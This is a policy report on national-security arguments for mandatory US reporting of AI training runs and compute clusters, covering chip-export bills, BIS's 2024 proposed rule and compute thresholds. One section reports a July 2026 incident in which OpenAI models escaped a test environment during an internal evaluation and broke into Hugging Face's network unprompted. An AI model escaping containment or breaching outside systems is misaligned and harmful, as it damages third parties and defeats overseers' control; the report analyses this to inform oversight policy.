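# National-security arguments for reporting AI compute inside the United States

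## What compute reporting is and whom it has to persuade

Compute reporting is a legal requirement that companies tell the government about their largest AI training runs or the largest clusters of AI chips they own. They don't need permission for either. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in 2024. Supporters of compute reporting need votes in Congress from members whose main worry is China, so they have made much of their case on national-security grounds.

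Many of those members already want the government to track chips closely, as long as the chips are abroad. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. Brian Mast of Florida, the committee's chairman, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if America exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military does not end up with them. According to the bill text in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the requirement covers chips that go to a foreign country or move within one, so it would not apply to a chip sent from a Texas warehouse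 to a Texas data centre.

Under a November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States do not need the licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American company that takes delivery in Malaysia must therefore report to the government every month, but no comparable federal duty appears to cover a cluster the same company builds in Texas.

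Reluctance to require compute reporting at home shows more in what people leave out of their proposals than in votes against it. In June 2026, a group of 22 think-tank fellows, former officials and campaigners wrote to the leaders of Congress about the annual defence bill, the NDAA (FDD Action, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). They made five requests, all aimed at China: tighter limits on chip sales, an end to Chinese firms' renting of American compute, action against smuggling, allied controls on chipmaking tools, and penalties for copying American models. Two of the requests would bind American companies. Cloud providers would have to check who their customers are, and companies would have to report chips that might be heading for barred buyers. The signatories therefore accept reporting on foreigners' conduct, but they did not ask for reports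 on American developers' own work, such as notice of training runs or clusters inside the United States.

### What there is to count

A training run is the process in which a model learns from data using compute. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the same chips also do inference, the work of answering users once training is over. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic steps, or operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A run the size of GPT-4's needs a computing cluster, a set of chips networked to work on one job for months.

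A training run produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without the weights, by training a new model on the original's answers. This method, called distillation, is the target of the letter's fifth request.

Export controls forbid sending certain goods and technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. For AI, they mainly cover chips and the machines that make them. A control on model weights also formally existed until BIS removed it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Buyers get round chip controls mainly through diversion and remote access. In diversion, someone passes legally sold chips on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. With remote access, a barred company rents chips over the internet while they stay in a permitted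 country.

Governments would rather measure what a model can do than how much computation went into training it. But Belfield points out that they often learn of an ability only after training or release, when the harm or theft may already have happened. Compute can serve as a stand-in earlier, because a company has to plan and pay for it in advance. It is also hard to hide, because frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come from perhaps five to ten companies, and many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. Belfield's argument depends on more compute continuing to yield better models. If better algorithms could do the same work with less compute, or developers could spread a training run over many distant sites, a government would learn less from counting compute.

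### Five duties that go by one name

"Reporting" in this debate can mean at least five things, and a legislator can back one and oppose another without contradiction.

The most direct form of compute reporting is notice of a training run. A developer tells the government that it is about to train, or has trained, a model above a compute threshold, which American policy set at 10²⁶ operations in 2023. The government learns who is working at that scale and roughly when a new model will exist, but not what the model can do or how well the developer guards the weights, unless the rules also require developers to report this. The paperwork should be light. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could manage a frontier run, and only once or twice a year.

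Under a register of clusters, owners report where their large data centres are and how much compute each holds. Officials can then see who could carry out a large training run, including companies that have never announced one. They cannot see how the machines are used, since a cluster large enough to train a frontier model may be used all year to answer customers' questions. Belfield would add usage reports and audits to show this. One method, which he takes from earlier work by Shavit, sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

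Another kind of reporting is a register of individual chips. Belfield proposes unique identifiers for advanced chips, followed by a chain of custody and random audits. The Chip Security Act would do part of this, but loosely and only for exports. According to Rehman, the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks by electronic ping and periodic on-site inspections. The government could use a chip register to see where each chip is and who holds it. The register would be the best of the five for finding smuggled hardware, but it would provide almost no information about how close anyone is to a dangerous model.

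Know-your-customer rules require companies that rent out compute to check their customers. The BIS rule of November 2026 contains a version for data centres abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, to companies from China and other restricted countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers come from those countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Customer checks miss developers that train on their own chips, which is a serious gap in coverage of the largest American companies.

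Finally, developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, that would require developers to promptly report loss of control over autonomous AI agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. The government would learn about failures that chip counts would not reveal, and the reports would not have to mention compute.

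Only notices of training runs and registers of clusters are compute reporting in the strict sense. Advocates and opponents both tend to confuse the five, but evidence for one may not support another. Evidence that smugglers move chips through Malaysia, for example, supports a chip register but gives little reason to require notice of training runs in California.

### The China hawks and the safety advocates

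In this report, a China hawk is a legislator or adviser who treats denying China advanced technology as a leading security aim. The most reliable way to identify one is by their actions. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, also of Michigan, sponsored. Mast wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales, and his committee passed it 42–2 in January 2026. In the Senate, Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the companion to the Chip Security Act, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), and Jim Banks of Indiana has championed several chip bills.

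This group also includes Democrats. Bill Foster of Illinois leads the Chip Security Act in the House alongside Huizenga. Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim joined two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts and Dave McCormick, on an earlier export bill, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Elizabeth Warren backs all three of the main chip bills now before Congress.

The hawks' argument starts from the scarcity of compute. David Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow who also signed the June letter, told the Senate Banking Committee that compute is likely to decide the contest with China. He said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Hawks have held to this position even against a president of their own party. When the Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Mast responded with his bill. Khawam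 recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority.

The hawks have no common position on domestic AI rules. According to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican and long-standing critic of Beijing, supports a nationwide moratorium on data centres, which goes far beyond any reporting duty. Mast talks of winning an "AI Arms Race", and a member who thinks in those terms will ask whether any domestic duty slows the American side. A member's support for a chip bill is therefore poor evidence of how they would vote on reporting by American developers.

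The people seeking support from national-security hawks come from organisations mainly concerned with harm from AI itself. Two such groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the June letter alongside staff of the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier promoted a letter from national-security experts supporting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). The group also wants to make developers disclose AI's role in building new models, a plan that *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October. The June letter does not include that request.

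Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lobbies Congress for limits on chip exports to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Warren in February 2026, and afterwards she told reporters that she and Banks would introduce a chip bill, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial stake in such limits, since Chinese developers with fewer American chips are weaker competitors. Nvidia has tried to use the alliance to discredit its members. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes a lobbying campaign that portrayed Republican chip limits as the work of "A.I. doomers".

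Both camps care about compute because it is physical and countable. Hawks want to withhold it from rivals, while safety advocates use it to judge who may soon have a dangerous model. The same records could serve both groups. Belfield notes that data-centre inspections could also show that no chips had leaked abroad. But his plan also gives wary hawks a reason to object, because notifying regulators of a training run is only the first step. Regulators might later demand a risk assessment, then approve runs in advance, and companies that refused oversight could lose the right to amass chips. A hawk who fears those later steps may well oppose even a mild reporting requirement.

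### How to tell whether anyone has moved

Five kinds of action can show that a legislator has been persuaded, from weakest evidence to strongest: a public statement, sponsorship of a bill, a committee vote, passage by a chamber, and enactment. A letter from outside experts does not count, because it shows only what advocates have agreed among themselves.

A bill that passes one chamber can still fail to become law. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The three chip bills of 2026 have got further. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put them in this year's defence bill, though Congress had yet to pass it. Passage in such a package is strong evidence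 of how the leaders who let a measure in view it, but weak evidence of how other members do, because they vote on the whole package.

Timing can also mislead, because the news may have influenced a vote more than the argument that came before it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the bills' late momentum to an espionage scandal around Nvidia's chief executive.

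### The position in December 2026

No federal duty to report domestic training runs or clusters appears to be in force. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration was making AI companies report safety tests under that act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. He favours self-policing by the industry, according to Sunnucks, in *Blue blowout*, and his recent acts fit that description. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that his executive order of 29 September 2026 puts no obligations on private parties and that the accord six technology companies signed with him the same day is voluntary. In January 2027 Democrats take control of both chambers, with at least 259 House seats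 to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 by Lau and colleagues' count, and Republicans such as Mast lose their committee chairs. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). If every Democrat votes yes, a reporting bill needs four Republican senators to pass, and eleven, with about 31 Republican representatives, to override a veto. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the four are within reach and that Trump might even sign a strong AI bill. Crowell & Moring is more guarded and calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The obvious people to ask first are Republicans who already vote with Democrats on chips.

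## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal

The most complete American design for compute reporting is a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 and appears never to have finalized. It sets out who would report, how often, and what officials would ask, so a legislator could take much of the text for a reporting bill from it. The proposal also contains the government's own security argument for domestic reporting, which differs in places from the one advocates now make to China hawks.

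The proposal grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, would have to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They would also have to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and computing power.

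The order defines a "dual-use" model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert build a biological weapon. A developer can't know before training whether a model will fit that description, so Biden also set numerical thresholds to apply until the department chose its own. The reporting duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

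### The survey of January 2024

BIS began by issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety results, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. The same day, she said the department was starting work on a separate requirement for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024).

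Major developers and compute providers sent initial answers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. This is some evidence that the largest companies will comply with a federal reporting duty, though nobody outside the government can tell how complete the answers were. A single survey also falls short of what Raimondo described, because it records a company's plans only as they stood when it replied, and BIS can send it only to companies it already knows about.

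The proposed rule was meant to fix both problems. BIS announced it on 9 September 2024 and published it in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with a month for comments. The rule would make reports quarterly and require a company that crossed a threshold to report without waiting for BIS to ask. Companies that had already answered the survey in full would report only changes.

### Two triggers

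Under the proposal, a company would have to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would apply to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines were connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second and which had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

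The training trigger depends on the training a company does or plans to do, while the cluster trigger depends only on the hardware's maximum speed, regardless of how the owner uses it.

BIS changed the order's interim test for a computing cluster. The interim test required links of 100 gigabits per second and covered only machines in a single data centre. The proposed rule required faster links but dropped the single-site condition, so two neighbouring buildings on one fast network could count as one cluster. The rule still refers to "data center networking", so it is unclear how far apart the buildings could be. BIS also moved the lower limit for biological models into a separate survey.

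The proposed reporting duty would cover American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. A cluster that an American company built through a branch in Malaysia would therefore count. So would one built by a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in an American state such as Delaware. The proposal's definition of a company also included universities and research centres.

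The training trigger leaves unclear whether a developer must add together the operations used in separate stages of training. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including both the initial stage and later fine-tuning. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 5 × 10²⁵ in a later one, the total would be over the limit, but the developer might argue that these were two runs and that neither was reportable. A bill that borrowed this language would need to settle whether the stages are counted together.

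### What the thresholds mean in chips

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. The count follows the rule's convention that multiplying two numbers and adding a third makes two operations. It also leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double a chip's advertised speed, because the rule excludes it. At that rate, the cluster trigger works out at

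10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

No training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If a 100,000-chip cluster achieves 40% of its maximum, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. It then reaches the training trigger in

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A cluster of 20,000 chips has a maximum of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the cluster trigger, so its owner does not have to report the cluster. At the same 40% of maximum speed, it performs 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, so a developer that uses it for one five-month run must report the run. About 16,000 chips would cross the training trigger in six months, and about 8,000 would in a year.

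The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise ones, and the rule refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision. If 8-bit operations count as operations "for AI training", about 50,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold, and a training run in 8-bit arithmetic reaches 10²⁶ operations in half the time.

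| H100 chips in one cluster | Maximum rate, 16-bit (operations per second) | Days to 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit | Days to 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit | Over the cluster trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 | 14 | On the line in 16-bit, over it in 8-bit |
| 60,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 48 | 24 | Only if 8-bit counts |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 145 | 72 | No |

BIS's export rules already had a solution to this problem. They use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so an H100 scores about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

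These figures also show why the rule would make a poor inventory of American chips. A company with five separate clusters of 20,000 chips would own as many chips as the company in the first row, but it would have no cluster to report unless fast links joined them. Locating chips would require a much lower threshold. The proposed threshold is sensible for finding companies that could train a very large model within weeks, at least for 2024 hardware.

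Both thresholds would soon become outdated. BIS observed in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), and at that pace it would grow sixteenfold in two years. As chips get faster, fewer are needed to build a reportable cluster. BIS therefore expected more companies to cross the thresholds, and Biden's order required the department to keep updating them.

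### One report from start to finish

Suppose that in March a developer decides to start a large training run in August. Its next notice is due on 15 April and must list all reportable activities planned before 15 October, including this run. The developer sends the notice by email. The other deadlines fall on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

BIS then replies with questions, and the developer has 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS tells the developer that the answers are incomplete, the developer must send a corrected version within 14 days, and this repeats until the answers are complete. If BIS asks for clarification, the developer has seven days to respond but can request more time. The rule sets no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so a short-staffed office could take months to send them.

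According to the Federal Register text, the questions must cover at least these topics:

- current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, including physical and cyber protection of the training process against "sophisticated threats"
- who owns and who holds the model weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did in response
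- anything else that bears on the models' safety and reliability, or on risks to national security.

The proposed rule covered much more than notice of a training run. Red-team results were to include tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, help to influence events, or copy itself.

Biden's order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but the proposed rule doesn't include either among the topics that BIS's questions must cover. BIS could have added questions about both, and presumably would have. A legislator who cares mainly about hardware would still want a bill to require both explicitly.

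None of this gives BIS a veto, so the developer can start its run in August even if BIS is still waiting for answers. Republicans nevertheless saw a licensing scheme in the order. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, described it as a move to "a permission based approval process". A Commerce official rejected that reading in Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

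Once the developer has nothing left to report, it must confirm this every quarter for seven consecutive quarters, and can then stop reporting until it crosses a threshold again. This works well enough for training runs but may leave a gap for clusters, because the order covered anyone who possesses a large cluster, whereas the rule is triggered by acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. On a literal reading, a company could report a cluster once, affirm for seven quarters that nothing had changed, and then stop reporting while the cluster kept running. After a few years, some entries on the government's list would show only that a company had once acquired a cluster.

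The quarterly calendar leaves a smaller gap. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 29-day run could finish it by mid-May, two months before it next had to report to BIS. The requirement to report plans six months ahead makes this less likely, because companies usually plan a run of that size well in advance, but a company can change its plans and the rule doesn't require it to update BIS between deadlines.

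Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would bar the government from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It had reason to be careful, since the answers would describe in one place how each leading American developer protects its model weights.

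BIS also did not propose a way to check whether the reports were true. Ansari notes that American, European and British AI policies all rely on compute figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but the proposal contains no schedule of inspections. Large American companies would probably report accurately because they have a lot to lose by lying to the government, but a company set up to hide a Chinese customer would have a strong reason to lie or not report at all.

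### The security case BIS made

BIS gave four security reasons for wanting the information. It started from the needs of the defence industry because it was relying on the Defense Production Act and so had to connect AI models to national defence. Opponents attacked this connection from the start. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one member asked what reporting on AI had to do with defence production.

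BIS first argued that the government needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable AI models, or had the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to stimulate more development. Makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS expected the most capable models to improve all of these products. Reporting would clearly provide the count. Of BIS's arguments, this one best fits the hawks' wish to win a race, because it treats reporting as a way to get better models to the armed forces sooner.

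BIS's next argument concerned reliability. A model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon could kill people, so BIS wanted to know how developers train their models to respond to different inputs and how they test them. The data it proposed to collect suits this purpose less well. A red-team test for biological weapons provides little information about whether a model will work in a tank. Most of the relevant information would have to come from answers under the catch-all topic on safety and reliability, and even good answers would not replace tests on the finished equipment.

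BIS also argued that a hostile government could disable or manipulate a model on which American forces depended. Officials would use companies' answers about cybersecurity to decide which models were safe enough for defence products and whether developers needed to do more. Two of the four topics directly concern protection, so the rule would have produced relevant answers, though these would have been the companies' own accounts.

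The last reason BIS gave was misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state groups, who might use American models to develop weapons. Red-team results would help the government prepare for this. BIS also mentioned making sure that safeguards were good enough to prevent the "theft or misuse" of models by adversaries, which is the closest the proposal comes to the argument about stolen model weights.

The proposed rule does not mention smuggling, diverted chips or China. Export controls appear once, in a list of subjects that industry surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually cover. Officials presented the rule in similar terms. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, spoke of understanding the capabilities and security of advanced systems. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant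 secretary for export administration, described a system for identifying new capabilities at the frontier. Although BIS is in charge of export controls, it did not use the proposal or its announcement to argue that domestic reports would help enforce them.

The 2024 proposal supports advocates' arguments about dangerous capabilities and, more briefly, theft. But they can't cite it when they tell China hawks that reporting would catch smugglers or improve export controls. The omission doesn't prove that the reports would be useless for export policy, because the Defense Production Act gave BIS a reason to stress defence production and leave out other arguments.

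### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. He confirmed this in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Some accounts, including Ansari's, attribute the revocation to the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), but Trump signed that order three days later, and its text already refers to 14110 as revoked. The later order added an instruction to review everything agencies had done under 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American AI dominance.

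The reporting rule was an obvious candidate for rescission, but it was still only a proposal, so no duty was in force. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the draft. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed, but its summary relies on a copy from November 2024. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting out a voluntary vetting process for developers of advanced models, but the White House went well beyond it before officials had implemented the order, PYMNTS reported.

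The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the legal power to require them. BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under it, and the 2012 order is not on Trump's list of revoked orders. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a president could issue another mandatory survey without new legislation. Legislators who want reporting to last would still need to pass a statute, since a president ended the 2023 requirement by revoking an order.

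There is no public account of how BIS used the answers to its January 2024 survey. BIS called the survey a pilot for the proposed rule, so officials presumably learned something about how to ask for the information. The proposed rule shows little sign of the data. BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" were over the thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had just surveyed the main developers, and it supported its claim about models in use with a public study by researchers at Epoch AI. Confidentiality may explain both choices. No public record appears to show whether BIS kept the answers after January 2025, or whether anyone used them to decide an export licence or investigate a theft. The law forbids BIS to publish the answers, so officials may have used them without disclosing it, but advocates of reporting can't cite a decision that the survey improved.

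## Knowing which firms are close to dangerous capabilities

Supporters of compute reporting argue that it would give the government early warning. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so officials who know about the largest training runs also know which developers may soon have a model with dangerous new abilities. They could test the model before its release, prepare for the attacks it makes possible, and help the developer guard the site. This appeals to China hawks because the government could act while an American company was still the only one with the model.

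Compute reporting is useful as a warning of dangerous capabilities only if large training runs are hard to hide, the size of a run is a reasonable guide to what the model can do, and officials can act on the warning. Even then, reports from American companies would show which of them is ahead, but not how far behind Chinese developers are.

### Seeing a large training run

A large training run leaves physical traces. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts including its share of the server, network and cooling. The 100,000 chips needed to reach BIS's proposed reporting threshold for clusters would therefore draw about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs a large grid connection, which the local utility knows about, and a cooling plant that satellites can photograph. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal even undeclared data centres by their heat.

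Someone who finds the site still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Ansari explains that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study shows how often this kind of monitoring would raise false alarms. Cloud providers have better data, and researchers have used measurements such as power draw and network traffic to build classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, which makes it harder to recognise from outside.

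These limits strengthen the case for asking developers directly, because developers know what they are training and often don't publish how much compute it took. OpenAI left training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, so Belfield's figure for that model is an outside estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on frontier models requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

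### From the size of a run to the ability of a model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, found in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. If the reporting threshold had fallen between the two amounts of compute, the government would have been told about GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

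Epoch attributed GPT-5's lower training compute to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in later stages it practises on problems and learns from its graded attempts. Developers have put more and more effort into these later stages, which by 2025 could add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Epoch expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception.

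A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. If a finished model is given longer to work on a hard problem, it can try several approaches and check the results, and it will solve some problems that it would get wrong in a quick reply. BIS's proposal would not count this compute towards the training trigger. The owner of a large cluster could therefore make a model more dangerous without having a new training run to report, although a register of clusters would show officials who had the hardware to do it.

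A fixed threshold also soon stops identifying the leading developers. If frontier compute has kept doubling every six months, a developer whose largest run in September 2024 used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the 10²⁶ trigger, would have reached 8 × 10²⁶ by September 2026, eight times the trigger. There appears to be no official count of the models above 10²⁶, and without a reporting duty the government has no reliable way to make one. If it received reports, officials would have to rank them by size to see which developers were ahead.

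Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can use better data, distillation and extra compute when a model answers to improve its abilities without adding many training operations. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments used them anyway, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine compute with other measures.

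Defenders of thresholds reply that officials would use the number only to decide which firms to question, and would judge the danger from the answers. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to update the number and replace the measure itself.

This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because including them only adds some paperwork, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold if nobody asks its developer anything. BIS's design would reduce this problem for established companies. Once a company had one reportable run or cluster, it would have to answer questions about all its current and planned training of dual-use models, apparently including smaller runs. OpenAI might have had to describe GPT-5 for that reason, whatever its size. A new company that distilled an existing model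 on rented chips could avoid reporting entirely. Compute reporting therefore works reasonably well for following a few rich developers, but it is a poor way to discover an unexpected one.

### What a notice would have told officials in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Nobody had told the models to do this. Five senators described the incident in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, OpenAI couldn't have told officials who was responsible.

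If BIS's 2024 rule had been in force, OpenAI's notice of 15 April would have listed any training run above 10²⁶ operations that the company planned to conduct before mid-October. Officials would have known whether to expect a larger model. BIS could also have asked for red-team results, including tests of whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. If the models had done well on those tests, BIS would have had a reason to ask how OpenAI isolates them during testing.

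Officials would not have learned that this evaluation was about to start or that the models could get out. The attack was not a training run, so its compute would not have counted towards the trigger. OpenAI's next notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack ended and five days before OpenAI traced it, so the notice would have left the attack out even if OpenAI had reported honestly. A duty to report incidents fits this case much better.

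The case shows that a model can do damage before its release, when the public and most officials may know little about it. This supports asking developers about models in training. It also shows why officials need information on tests and containment as well as compute.

### What officials can learn without a reporting duty

A legislator may reasonably ask why the government needs compute reports if developers already let officials test their models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to arrange such access. According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government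 access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30-day government access to frontier models, but participation is voluntary. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later draft allowed 90 days. The final order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence or preclearance. Compute reporting is neither, so a legislator could support both the order and a duty to report.

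Administration officials showed companies the scheme's detailed framework on 4 August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Axios' sources said that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model. Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, so a company's staff may be using early versions of a model before the government sees it.

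The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA's role in both setting the standard and judging which models meet it. Under this arrangement, no outside expert can catch a mistake.

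CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has had early access for longer. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These tests are far better evidence of danger than a count of computing operations.

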